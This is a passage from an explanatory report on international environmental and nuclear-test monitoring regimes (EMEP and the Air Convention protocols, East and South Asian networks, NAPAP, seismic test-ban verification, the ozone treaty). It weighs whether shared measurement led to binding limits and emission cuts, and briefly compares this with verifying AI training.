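This weakness probably made it easier for states to take part. A government that joined EMEP kept its own stations, chose its own emission factors and faced no inspectors. The Soviet Union, which had resisted even having stations on its territory, would hardly have accepted foreign officials at its power plants. When di Primio asked why compliance had come up so late, a senior official in the regime answered that a frank discussion needed a favourable political situation, which came only with the end of the Cold War.

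The reporting record also suggests that governments accepted measurement more easily than limits. Britain and the United States stayed out of the 1985 sulphur protocol, yet their records of reporting emissions were nearly perfect, and better than those of half the European countries that had joined. These two cases do not prove the point, since both countries were rich and had good statistics. Governments may also have done without verification because it was expensive and cheating on sulphur seemed less dangerous than cheating on missiles. But the record does show that some states would report their emissions without agreeing to cut them.

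Checks have since become stricter. The 1994 sulphur protocol created a committee to review implementation and deal with non-compliance. In 2018 the Executive Body adopted updated methods for technical reviews of national inventories, according to UNECE. Outside experts now examine the figures that governments submit, which answers part of di Primio's criticism, though those figures are still the governments' own estimates.

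### Russia and the Moscow centre after 2022

EMEP kept a centre in Moscow through the tensions of the 1980s and the collapse of the Soviet Union. The centre later specialised in modelling heavy metals and persistent organic pollutants. Its role in the programme ended after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. According to UNECE, the Executive Body decided in December 2023 to move the eastern modelling centre to the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana, Slovenia, from 1 January 2024.

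*Russia withdrawing from Protocol to Transboundary Air Pollution Convention*, a report by the Russian news agency TASS, says that Ukraine proposed the move and all European delegations supported it. The Council of the EU's *Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution (CLRTAP)* (2024), a compilation of EU statements, confirms the EU's support. The EU also welcomed offers from Georgia and Ukraine to host a further centre, which would help countries in Eastern Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia work with EMEP.

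Russia responded by leaving the funding protocol. Any party may do so once it has belonged for five years, and the withdrawal takes effect 90 days after the UN receives the notice. Russia gave notice on 23 July 2024, and its withdrawal took effect on 21 October (United Nations, *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution*, 2024). The country with the largest share in the 1995 scale could thus end its obligation to pay in three months. Mandatory contributions had protected EMEP from governments that paid late or trimmed their budgets, but they could not stop a government from leaving for political reasons.

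Money had been a point of conflict before the move. Interfax's *Russia not to pay 2023 contribution to UN Economic Commission for Europe* (2024) reports that the Russian government ordered its officials not to pay that year's contribution. Fakti's *Russia refused to pay its contribution to the European Economic Commission* (2025) reports that Russia also withheld its contributions for 2022 and 2024. Neither report mentions EMEP, which has a separate fund.

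Russia remains in the Air Convention, and it kept reporting its emissions for at least a time after the shared centre in Moscow stopped being part of EMEP. Umweltbundesamt's *Technical Annual Status Report (Stage 2) for the CLRTAP Inventory Review* (2024) examines an inventory that Russia submitted in 2024, in which power and heating plants account for 19.9 per cent of nitrogen oxide emissions in 2022. The Moscow centre still models cross-border pollution under the name ESC "EAST", but outside EMEP.

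## How did the measurements become binding limits, and did they cause the cuts?

In 1984 Canada and nine European countries agreed in Ottawa to cut their sulphur dioxide emissions by at least 30 per cent by 1993, Time's *Diplomacy* reported. The group became known as the "30% Club", and its members shamed governments that did not join. Its declaration had no legal force. Byrne describes it as an attempt by Scandinavian governments, impatient with slow progress under the Air Convention, to push the convention's other members towards binding commitments.

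In July 1985, 21 countries signed the Helsinki Protocol, which made the same 30 per cent cut legally binding. The largest European polluters that refused to sign were the United Kingdom, Poland and Spain, which together produced about 23 per cent of Europe's sulphur emissions in 1980, according to *Acid Lessons?* (Wettestad, 1996). The United States and Yugoslavia also did not sign.

The 30 per cent target was a political choice. EMEP's models already showed that sulphur from some countries did much more to acidify Scandinavia than sulphur from others, but the protocol required the same percentage cut from every party. A flat rate had the advantage that governments could agree on it quickly. The target was also easy for many parties to meet, and all but five had done so by 1989, four years before the deadline. Even in Britain, which refused to sign, emissions fell by 37 per cent between 1970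 and 1984, apparently because of recession and a shift to natural gas.

### From equal cuts to critical loads

The next protocol, signed in Sofia in 1988, required countries to bring nitrogen oxide emissions back to their 1987 level by the end of 1994. This time Britain and the United States signed. Twelve European countries also made a non-binding pledge to cut nitrogen oxides by 30 per cent by 1998, but only three did. Byrne suggests that the pledge had less effect than the 30% Club because its main backers had been environmental groups rather than governments. The pollution's sources probably mattered too. Much of Europe's sulphur came from power stations, which a government could order to install filters. Cars were a major source of nitrogen oxides, and in West Germany traffic was growing while drivers were slow to replace their old cars.

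The Sofia Protocol also introduced the critical load, the amount of pollution an ecosystem can receive without significant harm, as far as is currently known. Concawe, an oil industry research body, notes that critical loads in the most sensitive parts of northern Europe are up to a hundred times lower than in much of the south. An amount of sulphur that kills fish in a Norwegian lake may do no measurable harm in southern Europe, and a flat percentage cut does not reflect this difference.

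The Oslo Protocol of 1994 did take account of it, by giving each country its own limit on sulphur. Negotiators used RAINS, a computer model from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna. The model combined three kinds of information:

- what each country would have to pay for successively larger cuts
- how much of each country's sulphur landed in each place, which came from EMEP's source-receptor matrices
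- how much sulphur each place could tolerate

RAINS then searched for the cheapest set of national cuts that would bring deposition down to a chosen level everywhere. In simplified form, the problem is

$$\min_{r}\ \sum_i C_i(r_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i T_{ij}(E_i-r_i)\le D_j^{*}\ \text{ for every place } j$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the cut made by country *i*, *C*ᵢ is the cost of that cut, *E*ᵢ and *T*ᵢⱼ are emissions and transfer coefficients as before, and *D*ⱼ\* is the highest deposition that negotiators will accept at *j*.

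The invented lake district from the earlier example receives 40 units of sulphur a year, from 30 per cent of country A's 100 units and 10 per cent of country B's 100 units. If its critical load is 20 units a year, the gap is 20 units, and closing 60 per cent of that gap means reducing the sulphur that lands there by 12 units a year.

A flat 30 per cent cut would achieve this. A and B would each remove 30 units of emissions. A's cut would lower deposition by 9 and B's would lower it by 3. If only A made cuts, it would have to remove 40 units (40 × 0.3 = 12), compared with 60 for the two together. This would be cheaper unless removing a unit cost more than three times as much in A as in B.

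The calculation also shows that no agreement can reach the target without A, because deposition would fall by only 10 units even if B shut down every chimney it has. A would object that it was paying for everything while B paid nothing, and the model does not settle whether that is fair. But the two governments could now argue about how to share a known cost without also arguing about whose sulphur was in the lakes.

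Negotiators accepted very unequal targets on this basis. According to Patt's *Transboundary air pollution*, Germany promised to cut its sulphur emissions by 87 per cent and Greece by 4 per cent. IIASA, the institute that built the RAINS model, says that negotiators without technical training quickly learned to use it to estimate what a proposed measure would cost and achieve. Byrne adds that negotiators could compare RAINS with two other models, which made the process more credible.

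Governments still bargained over the result. They left the most sensitive 5 per cent of ecosystems in each map square out of the calculation, because protecting them would have cost too much. For the rest, they aimed to close 60 per cent of the gap between deposition and critical loads (Wettestad says at least 50 per cent). Scientists could estimate the gap, but how much of it to close was a political choice, as the 30 per cent had been. Britain promised to cut its emissions by 80 per cent from 1980 levels by 2010. By Wettestad's account, even that cut would have left British emissions about 50 per cent too high to respect critical loads.

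### Later protocols and the current revision

The Air Convention now has seven protocols that limit emissions, besides the one that funds EMEP.

| Protocol | Pollutants | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 1985 | Sulphur | Cut by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993 |
| Sofia, 1988 | Nitrogen oxides | Return to 1987 levels by the end of 1994 |
| Geneva, 1991 | Volatile organic compounds (vapours that help to form ozone) | Cut by 30% by 1999, with easier options for some countries |
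| Oslo, 1994 | Sulphur | Meet separate national ceilings for 2000, 2005 and 2010 |
| Aarhus, 1998 | Heavy metals | Limit emissions |
| Aarhus, 1998 | Persistent organic pollutants | Ban, phase out or restrict the substances |
| Gothenburg, 1999 | Sulphur, nitrogen oxides, volatile organic compounds and ammonia | Meet separate national ceilings for 2010 |

The Gothenburg Protocol extended the Oslo method to several pollutants at once because their effects overlap. Sulphur, nitrogen oxides and ammonia all acidify soil, for example, so a country may be able to protect a forest more cheaply by cutting one than by cutting another. The European Commission did not sign because it thought the protocol's ceilings were too weak. The European Union joined in 2003, after adopting stricter ceilings of its own.

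Governments are now revising this protocol. At a meeting in December 2025, they agreed to calculate new national targets that would halve the damage to health and ecosystems by 2040, compared with 2015, according to *Air Convention advances Gothenburg Protocol revision*, a report by the environmental group AirClim. They had not settled whether the halving should apply to the most sensitive ecosystems or to those of medium sensitivity. The first option would require much larger cuts, especially in ammonia from farming. Britain wanted the technical rules for farms to be voluntary guidance. AirClim did not expect an agreement before the end of 2027, four years after the revision began, even though countries have shared measurements for nearly 50 years.

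### Did monitoring make the protocols possible?

The evidence differs for three claims about the Air Convention: that monitoring made the agreements possible, that the agreements cut emissions, and that monitoring cut emissions. People who praise the Convention often fail to distinguish these claims.

The case that monitoring made agreement possible is much stronger for the Oslo Protocol than for the Helsinki Protocol. Governments could agree on Helsinki's flat 30 per cent cut without a source-receptor matrix. They needed emission figures for 1980 as a starting point, but rough ones were enough. However, the Helsinki Protocol also let a country cut the sulphur that crossed its borders instead of its total emissions, and only a transport model could estimate that quantity. Negotiators could not have worked out the Oslo Protocol's national targets without the matrices and a map of critical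 loads.

Britain's refusal in 1985 shows a limit of the early monitoring. A government that does not want to act can accept a shared measurement and dispute something else that nobody has measured jointly. British officials by that year accepted that sulphur crossed borders but disputed the damage, and EMEP's stations measured only deposition. The Central Electricity Generating Board, the state company that ran the power stations, paid for almost half of British research on acid rain in the early 1980s.

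### Tote-board diplomacy

None of the sulphur protocols included a penalty for missing a target. *European acid rain* (Levy 1993) gave the best-known explanation of how they could still have changed what governments did. Levy called it "tote-board diplomacy", after the boards that show running totals of bets at a racecourse. In this account, governments announce what they will do and report their emissions, so everybody can compare them. Neighbouring governments and campaigners at home can then use the comparison to embarrass the ones that are behind.

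Monitoring is part of this explanation because the scoreboard requires figures that countries report on roughly the same terms. It also requires a standard, such as the 30 per cent target, to separate good scores from bad. A table of emissions alone would not have shown British voters that their government was falling short.

Two large polluters changed their policies in the 1980s, and they are the obvious places to look for this kind of pressure.

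### West Germany acted because of its own forests

West Germany had resisted targets during the negotiations for the 1979 convention. In 1981 the magazine *Der Spiegel* ran a three-part series on *Waldsterben*, or forest death, and a government advisory council reported that sulphur dioxide might be damaging plants. Officials estimated that about 8 per cent of the country's forest was damaged in 1982. Their estimate rose to 34 per cent in 1983 and just over 50 per cent in October 1984.

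Wettestad cites a study by Boehmer-Christiansen and Skea, who found that German scientists knew these early surveys lacked validity, since they only listed poorly understood symptoms imprecisely. The scientists still supported acting as a precaution and did not oppose new controls. Politics also favoured action, because the new Green party was taking votes from the established parties and some of the worst-affected forest was in Bavaria, the home of one of the governing parties.

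In 1983 the West German government adopted a regulation for large combustion plants that aimed to halve their sulphur dioxide emissions by 1993. Between 1983 and 1988, power companies fitted most coal-fired stations with equipment to remove sulphur from their smoke. Cleaning up the power stations cost about 21 billion marks. By 1989 West Germany had cut its sulphur emissions by about 55 per cent.

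The regulation came before the 30% Club and went further than the Helsinki Protocol, so Wettestad puts the extra cost of complying with the protocol at close to zero. Sprinz and Wahl likewise find in *Reversing Course* that damage at home changed West German policy first, and that the country's diplomacy then served mainly to make others follow. West Germany had good reason to want this, since about half of its air pollution came from abroad and its industry did not want to compete with foreign firms that had no such costs. The most expensive policy change in the Air Convention's early history therefore resulted more from national tree surveys, which were unreliable, than from the careful joint monitoring of rain.

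### Britain acted under pressure, but its emissions were already falling

Britain had less to gain from acting. Other countries contributed only about 10 per cent of the acidity in its rain, and much of its own sulphur blew away to the east. In 1984 the Department of the Environment argued in Margaret Thatcher's inner circle for joining the 30% Club, but it lost to the Central Electricity Generating Board, which stressed the scientific uncertainty. The board said that fitting two power stations with sulphur-removal equipment and cutting emissions by 30 per cent would cost £2 billion and raise electricity prices by a tenth. Friends of the Earth calculated that a 60 per cent cut in the board's emissions would raise prices by only 4 per cent. Wettestad knew of no independent estimate that could have settled the disagreement.

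In 1986 the board announced that it would install the equipment at three power stations. Its chairman, Lord Marshall, had visited Scandinavia that year, and the first results were arriving from the joint research programme with Sweden and Norway. The decision is probably the best sign that shared science changed a reluctant polluter's mind. British industry had helped to pay for the research, which made the findings harder to dismiss.

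Two years later Britain accepted a European Community directive that required it to cut sulphur emissions from existing large plants by 20 per cent by 1993, 40 per cent by 1998 and 60 per cent by 2003, all from 1980 levels. West Germany had started the negotiations in 1984.

Wettestad quotes Levy's judgement that the British measures would have been "highly unlikely" without the Helsinki Protocol, because the protocol became a landmark in the domestic debate. Levy also gives West German pressure within the European Community much of the credit for the changes from 1988 on. Boehmer-Christiansen and Skea give it more credit than Levy does, concluding that pressure from West Germany and the Community succeeded and pressure from Scandinavia did not, even though Scandinavia had conclusive evidence of damage from British sulphur. The disagreement is hard to settle because Britain faced all of these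 pressures at once.

Britain's change of policy explains little of the fall in its emissions between 1980 and 1993. They fell by 37 per cent, enough to meet the target that Britain had rejected, but Wettestad attributes this mainly to recession and changes in energy use. Work on the power stations began only in the early 1990s.

### What the statistical studies found

The parties to the Helsinki Protocol cut their sulphur emissions by about 48 per cent overall by 1993, and all of them met the target. To find out what the protocol contributed, researchers have to estimate what the same countries would have emitted without it.

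Murdoch, Sandler and Sargent (1997), in *A Tale of Two Collectives*, tested a model of how 25 European countries cut emissions, allowing for pollution that drifted between them. The model explained the cuts in sulphur well and those in nitrogen oxides less well. According to Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, the study covered only countries to which the protocols applied, so it could not show what would have happened without them. Later economists have interpreted the study in opposite ways. Bratberg, Tjøtta and Øines (2003), in *Do voluntary international environmental agreements work?*, cite it for the view that such treaties mostly write down what governments would have done anyway. Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007), in *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, list it among the studies that found an effect on sulphur.

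Most of the later studies compare countries that ratified a protocol with countries that did not. Suppose emissions fall by 40 per cent in the first group and by 25 per cent in the second. Under the method, called difference-in-differences, the protocol's estimated effect is the difference of 15 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if emissions in both groups would have changed by the same percentage without the protocol.

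Bratberg and colleagues applied the method to nitrogen oxides in 25 countries from 1980 to 1996. The 18 countries that had ratified the Sofia Protocol by the end of 1994 cut their emissions by about 2.4 per cent a year more than they would have otherwise. In the version published in 2005, which used 23 countries and data from 1985 onwards, the estimated effect was about 2.1 per cent a year.

The results for sulphur were less encouraging. Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the effectiveness of international environmental agreements*, criticised earlier work for ignoring that governments choose whether to ratify. A government whose emissions are already falling can join at little expense, and the treaty then appears to have caused the fall. They studied 19 European countries from 1980 to 1994 and found large cuts among those that ratified the Helsinki Protocol, but no significant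 effect of the protocol itself. In 2010 the economist Helen Naughton reached the same conclusion about both sulphur protocols using data on 16 countries, but found that the Sofia Protocol reduced nitrogen oxides.

Aakvik and Tjøtta used data on 30 European countries between 1960 and 2002 to test whether the Helsinki and Oslo Protocols reduced sulphur emissions, and their results changed between versions of the paper. In the 2007 version, they found that the Helsinki Protocol cut emissions by about 3 per cent a year and the Oslo Protocol by about 4 per cent. In the published version (Aakvik and Tjøtta 2011), they let each country's emissions follow its own curved trend and found no significant effect of either protocol.

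The trends are meant to prevent a decline that had already begun from being attributed to a treaty. But if a country's emissions start to bend downwards at about the time it joins, a curve fitted to its whole record will follow that bend, and little of the decline will be attributed to the treaty. Isaksen repeated the analysis and found that these trends were the main reason the estimated effect was small and insignificant.

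Isaksen's own study instead compared each country that ratified with a "synthetic" twin, a weighted mixture of non-ratifying countries whose emissions had moved similarly before the treaty. The study used a global database that begins in 1970, so the mixtures could include countries far from Europe, such as New Zealand. Isaksen left out Germany and the countries of the former Soviet bloc, where the collapse of communism would have hidden any effect of a treaty.

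By 1993 sulphur emissions had fallen by 49 per cent in the ratifying countries and by 27 per cent in their synthetic twins. Isaksen attributes the difference of 22 percentage points to the Helsinki Protocol. Using the same method, Isaksen found that the Sofia Protocol prevented a rise of about 20 per cent in nitrogen oxide emissions by 1994, and that the 1991 Geneva Protocol accounted for about 17 percentage points of a 37.5 per cent fall in emissions of volatile organic compounds.

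The sulphur result depends heavily on when the treaty's effect is assumed to begin. Isaksen counts from 1980, the year after governments signed the Air Convention, and most of the difference had appeared by 1985, when governments adopted the Helsinki Protocol. If the count begins in 1987, when the protocol came into force, the effect is small and statistically insignificant.

Isaksen argues that governments started early because they expected limits on sulphur, and perhaps because they knew that 1980 would be the base year. This is possible, since the convention made sulphur its first priority. But Isaksen also acknowledges that countries with falling emissions may have been more inclined to ratify. France, for example, was replacing coal and oil with nuclear power in these years, and would have emitted less sulphur even without a treaty. The synthetic twins match earlier emissions, income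 and reliance on fossil fuels, but they cannot match energy plans that had not yet taken effect.

The twins often included Britain, which may have cut emissions under the same international pressure, and this would hide part of the effect. Removing all members of the Air Convention from the twins raised the average effect over the period from 18 to 28 per cent, although a measure less sensitive to extreme cases rose only from 17 to 19 per cent. However, the result is weaker in a test that allows for correlation between neighbouring countries, where it is significant only at the 10 per cent level, not the usual 5 per cent.

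The evidence of an effect is no better for the Oslo Protocol, which relied most on shared science. In 2003 the economists Michael Finus and Sigve Tjøtta simulated the cuts each country would have chosen purely in its own interest and found that the protocol's targets required little more. A treaty based on sophisticated science can divide up the cuts more cheaply without leading governments to make larger ones.

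European law complicates all these estimates. Byrne notes that the 1988 directive on combustion plants was linked to the Air Convention, and that the European Union adopted its air pollution laws partly to meet its commitments under the convention, so cuts that follow from these laws may be an indirect result of the protocols. But European governments might have passed similar laws anyway to stop countries with lax rules from undercutting the others, a point Isaksen makes about the rules on nitrogen oxides. After 1992 the Union became the main influence on its members' policies.

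The protocols probably had some effect, more clearly on nitrogen oxides than on sulphur. Even by Isaksen's high estimate, they caused less than half of the fall in sulphur by 1993. The World Resources Institute's claim that the Air Convention "prevented 600,000 premature deaths annually in Europe" is therefore weakly supported, unless that figure leaves out the improvements that would have happened anyway.

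### Did monitoring itself cut emissions?

None of these studies isolates the effect of monitoring. Most of them compare groups of European countries that nearly all belonged to the Air Convention and shared data through EMEP. If monitoring had made every member cut its emissions by the same amount, these comparisons would not show the effect. Isaksen's twins include countries outside the convention, so that study comes closer to testing whether monitoring reduced emissions, but its result combines the effects of the monitoring, the convention, the 30% Club and the protocol.

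The countries that refused to sign the Helsinki Protocol give a rough indication of whether monitoring alone led to cuts. Between 1980 and 1989 sulphur emissions rose by 28 per cent in Turkey and 40 per cent in Yugoslavia, although both belonged to the convention. Portugal's emissions were also higher in 1993 than in 1980. These were poorer countries with growing demand for energy, and their emissions might have risen faster without monitoring. But belonging to a joint measurement programme was not enough to make a government cut its emissions.

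## What happened elsewhere when monitoring came first?

The Air Convention is only one success, and it may have succeeded for reasons that had little to do with monitoring. Two Asian networks later copied EMEP, so they are the closest thing to a repeat of the experiment. In the United States, a large research programme studied acid rain for a decade while Congress argued about limits. Seismologists from both Cold War blocs practised detecting nuclear tests for twenty years before there was a treaty to ban them. The ozone treaty is a useful contrast because governments signed it before scientists had explained the ozone hole.

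### East Asia has stations but no agreed emission figures

Agenda 21, the action plan from the 1992 UN environment conference in Rio de Janeiro, called for Europe's experience with air pollution to be shared with other regions. *Formation of an East Asian Regime for Acid Rain Control* (Takahashi, 2000) describes how Japan's Environment Agency responded by starting the Acid Deposition Monitoring Network in East Asia (EANET). Ten countries ran a trial from 1998 to 2000, and regular work began in January 2001. The network now has 13 members, including China, Japan, South Korea, Russia and most of South-East Asia.

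EANET does much of what EMEP's chemists do. Its members follow common manuals, and a centre in Niigata, Japan, coordinates quality checks and compiles the data. The network had 54 sites and published a regional report every five years, according to the OECD working paper *Study of International Regulatory Co-operation (IRC) Arrangements for Air Quality* (Kauffmann and Saffirio, 2020).

No binding emission cuts have followed. EANET's governing document, the *Instrument for Strengthening the Acid Deposition Monitoring Network in East Asia*, aims at "a common understanding" of acid deposition and does not require members to reduce emissions. Any country may leave at any time by giving written notice. Japan's Ministry of the Environment's *Outcome of the 27th Session of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the members adopted a plan for 2026 to 2030 that adds fine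 particles, ozone and other pollutants. The projects they approved for 2026 are still about measurement, training and research.

Budget size does not explain the difference from Europe. EANET's secretariat and centre had a combined budget of about $1.6 million in 2013, according to figures published by APMMN, a mercury-monitoring network. EMEP's shared budget a few years earlier was about $2.1 million. But a protocol requires EMEP's European members to pay their shares, whereas EANET's members choose how much to give. Japan is the largest contributor, according to its Ministry of the Environment's *Acid Deposition Monitoring Network in East Asia*. Japan also hosts the centre, and some members have doubted whether the network's management was transparent.

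A more serious gap is that EANET, unlike EMEP, has no agreed national emission figures to compare with its measurements. Without them, nobody can produce a source-receptor matrix that both Japan and China would accept. Kauffmann and Saffirio found that experts in the region's various programmes had failed to agree on a common method for reporting emissions, or on how much pollution each country sends to the others.

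In the 2016 *Review of Regional Air Pollution Control Mechanisms*, Rouïl judged that the region's stations and modelling teams were mature enough to support a process like Europe's. Rouïl's first priority was a regional emission inventory, which is sensitive because it touches on each country's economic activity. The Soviet Union had objected on similar grounds in the 1970s, and EMEP got round the objection with the border calculations.

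Experts also had to divide their attention among rival forums. South Korea has led a separate research project with China and Japan since 1995, and it prefers this smaller group to the broad Asian network that Japan supports. Yarime and Li (2018), in *Facilitating International Cooperation on Air Pollution in East Asia*, blame the region's weak results partly on this fragmentation among experts. For years the three governments kept the Korean-led project's annual reports confidential. In November 2019 they published a summary that attributed 32 per cent of the fine particles in three South Korean cities to China, but no negotiation on limits followed.

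Acid rain damage was probably also less alarming in East Asia than in Scandinavia, and Japan had no equivalent of Norway's dead lakes to point to in negotiations. Wübbeke's *Saurer Regen über Nordostasien* (2011) describes considerable damage in Japan and South Korea. But *Development of science and policy related to acid deposition in East Asia* (2022), a later review of 30 years of research by Akimoto, Sato, Sase and colleagues, found only limited acidification of lakes, rivers and forest soils, and no reported decline in fish.

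Fine-particle levels in China's most populated areas fell anyway, by 21 to 42 per cent under a national plan for 2013 to 2017, according to the Stockholm Environment Institute's *Developing Regional Cooperation on Air Pollution in Northeast Asia* (2021). The government restricted new coal plants and cars and replaced household coal boilers because of severe pollution in its own cities. As in West Germany thirty years earlier, damage at home did more to make a large polluter cut emissions than its neighbours' measurements had.

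### South Asia's programme faded when Swedish money ended

In April 1998 eight countries adopted the Malé Declaration on air pollution. India and Pakistan both joined, along with Bangladesh, Bhutan, Iran, the Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka. The Stockholm Environment Institute helped organise the talks in an attempt to transfer Europe's approach, and parts of the declaration echoed the Air Convention. The members trained staff, set up monitoring, worked on emission inventories and studied damage to crops.

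Sweden's aid agency, Sida, paid for this from 1999 to 2013. Its own evaluation, *Regional Air Pollution in Developing Countries (RAPIDC) 1998–2007*, praised the technical results but found the programme weak on policy analysis and on ways of reducing pollution. In 2011 the members agreed to make voluntary contributions. That year SDPI, a Pakistani research institute, completed a study of whether the region needed a legally binding instrument (*Malé Declaration*, 2011), but none followed.

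Activity declined once the Swedish money stopped. SEI, which had coordinated the effort, also attributes the decline to the lack of a negotiation. Governments had no upcoming policy decision that required better data, so they concentrated on their national programmes. A sister programme in southern Africa, with the same donor, also declined.

By 2023 the declaration had neither enough money nor an institution committed to hosting it, according to its regional facilitator, Kamyotra, in *Malé Declaration on Control and Prevention of Air Pollution* (2023). Kamyotra also cites a World Bank estimate that the region's air pollution causes more than two million premature deaths a year, so a lack of harm cannot explain the stalemate. In March 2026, 28 years after the governments first agreed to cooperate, Surapipith's *How to Advance Regional Action in IGP-HF* still recommended a regional emission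 inventory and a data-sharing platform.

There are signs of a revival. In July 2026 officials from seven member states finished a new text, according to *South Asia commits to Address Transboundary Air pollution* (2026), an announcement by SACEP, the region's intergovernmental environment programme. SACEP became the declaration's secretariat, and its governing council still had to approve the text. The announcement gives no emission limits.

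### The United States studied acid rain for ten years before it legislated

Congress created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) in 1980 and gave it ten years. Several federal agencies ran it together and spent more than $500 million. NAPAP did both monitoring and assessment. It helped pay for a national network that sampled rain. It also surveyed thousands of lakes and streams, compiled data on power plant emissions, and reviewed what the findings meant for forests, fish, crops and buildings.

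For most of those years the Reagan administration opposed new limits, arguing that the science was not ready. Environmental groups, the Canadian government and many members of Congress accused it of using research as an excuse for delay. They had a reasonable case, because a National Research Council committee had already concluded in 1983 that sulphur deposition, averaged over eastern North America and over a year, would fall roughly in proportion to emissions. That finding was enough to justify a first cut in emissions, though not to predict how a particular lake would respond.

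The dispute intensified in September 1987, when NAPAP published an interim assessment that described the damage as limited. Its summary counted a lake as acidic only below pH 5, although some fish and many smaller creatures are harmed at higher pH values. The programme's director left soon afterwards. Either side could cite even the later, less contested figures. About 4 per cent of lakes in the sensitive regions NAPAP surveyed were acidic, but the share in New York's Adirondack mountains was 14 per cent.

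President George H. W. Bush signed the limits into law in November 1990, and NAPAP's final integrated assessment came out the following year. Drafts and technical reports had been circulating, but the main decisions did not depend on them. The law required annual sulphur dioxide emissions to fall 10 million tons below the 1980 level, a target that had appeared in bills since the early 1980s. The idea of letting power companies trade emission permits came from economists and an environmental group.

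Congress did use one NAPAP product directly. The law cites the programme's 1985 emissions inventory, which gave the starting emission rates for individual power plants. Lawmakers needed those figures to allocate permits, even if they had no interest in lake chemistry. The same law that limited emissions also required companies to install and pay for instruments that measured them continuously, and it fined companies for every ton above their permits.

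The charge that NAPAP delayed action is only partly fair. Legislators from coal states had blocked bills throughout the 1980s and would have done so without a research programme. The deadlock broke in 1989, when Bush took office with a promise to act and George Mitchell, a senator from Maine who had long campaigned on acid rain, became Senate majority leader. Research gave opponents a respectable argument, but finishing it did not change the outcome. The United States signed an air quality agreement with Canada in 1991, after settling its domestic policy on acid rain.

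### Seismologists rehearsed a test ban for twenty years

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, and for decades governments disagreed about whether anyone could tell the two apart well enough to police a test ban. At a conference of experts from East and West in 1958, the British delegation proposed a network of about 170 control posts. Even that network would have left some events unidentified, and inspectors would have had to visit the sites. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), Soviet experts expected about 20 unidentified events a year and American experts about 100. Nobody built the network, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom banned tests everywhere except underground.

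Sweden looked for partial progress by separating the technical question from the political one (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, 2019). In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted Sweden's proposal for a Group of Scientific Experts, whose members included the United States, the Soviet Union, both German states, Poland and India. The group was to design a worldwide system for detecting and locating seismic events. It had no mandate to negotiate a ban or to accuse anyone of breaking one.

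This was a considerable change for Moscow. The Belfer Center's *Arctic Technical Cooperation Amid Geopolitical Fragmentation* reports that the Soviet Union had treated even earthquake information as a state secret during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research campaign in 1957–58. The Belfer Center concludes from other Cold War cases that governments shared data when they valued the other side's data more than they feared giving away their own. That fits seismology, because a country needs distant stations to locate a distant explosion.

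Seismic waves from one event reach different stations at different times, and analysts use the differences to work out where and when it happened. The Group divided data into two levels. Level I was a short summary of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength. Level II was the full recording, or waveform, which is far bulkier but helps analysts estimate an event's depth. Depth helps them tell earthquakes from bomb tests, because most earthquakes occur deeper than anyone can drill a hole for a bomb.

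Participants in the first large trial, in 1984, used mainly natural earthquakes and exchanged only Level I data, mostly over the communication lines of the world's weather services. In August 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging waveforms as well. The second trial, with 60 stations in 34 countries, did so for 42 days in 1991. Data centres in Moscow, Washington, Stockholm and Canberra each analysed the results and then reconciled their lists of events.

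The Group's report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991) openly described the system's problems. About a fifth of some 65,000 reported signals arrived late, and analysts could not link more than half of the signals to any event. Only about 40 per cent of the events in the final lists had been reported by all four centres. Half of the stations were in or near Europe, so the system recorded many small quarry blasts there and missed comparable events in Africa and South America. The Group had not yet studied how to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, the question that had prompted the exercise.

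These failures were useful because no treaty yet depended on the results. The third trial began full operation in January 1995 and replaced the four parallel centres with one prototype centre. By then governments were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and could draw on a system that was already running. Late in 1995 the Group prepared to recommend which auxiliary seismic stations the treaty should include (Mykkeltveit and Kradolfer, 1995, *Recommendation on Auxiliary Seismic Stations for the IMS Network*). It also advised the Conference on Disarmament on how to turn the trial into the treaty's International Monitoring System without switching anything off.

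Ringdal (1996), the Group's scientific secretary, credits the Group with making seismic monitoring the most developed of the treaty's four detection methods. The other three detect sound in the air, sound in the oceans, and radioactive material in the air, and they follow the same basic design. The treaty lists 170 seismic stations, coincidentally about the number of posts the British suggested in 1958.

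The treaty opened for signature in September 1996 but is still not in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, when opponents argued among other things that small tests might escape detection. China has signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In June 2026 the treaty's preparatory organisation still described its task as getting the system ready for the treaty's entry into force (CTBTO, 2026). The stations already operate, and they recorded all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

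According to material published by the CTBTO, progress on verification came before progress in the political talks and made it easier. The claim about timing is plainly true. The claim that verification helped is believable for 1994 to 1996, when negotiators finished a complicated treaty in under three years. But the Group of Scientific Experts had been meeting since 1976, and its work could not save the three-power talks that broke down in 1980. The end of the Cold War and the testing moratoria that followed made a treaty politically possible, and long preparation then let governments act quickly.

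Nuclear test monitoring is the closest of these cases to monitoring a security technology, because governments were measuring something they considered vital to their defence. They managed it partly because the international centre supplies data and lists of events but leaves the most sensitive judgement, whether an event was a nuclear test, to each government. It also helped that instruments can detect the shaking from a large underground test thousands of kilometres away. Training an AI model produces no such signal.

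### Governments limited CFCs before they could explain the ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone, which absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. Within a few years, the United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays. They based the bans on laboratory chemistry and models, since no measured loss of ozone could be attributed to CFCs at the time.

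In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty that set no limits on CFCs. Two months later three British scientists reported that October ozone over the Halley research station in Antarctica had fallen by a third or more since the early 1970s, a loss no model had predicted. Scientists at Halley had been measuring ozone since the International Geophysical Year, for reasons unrelated to CFCs.

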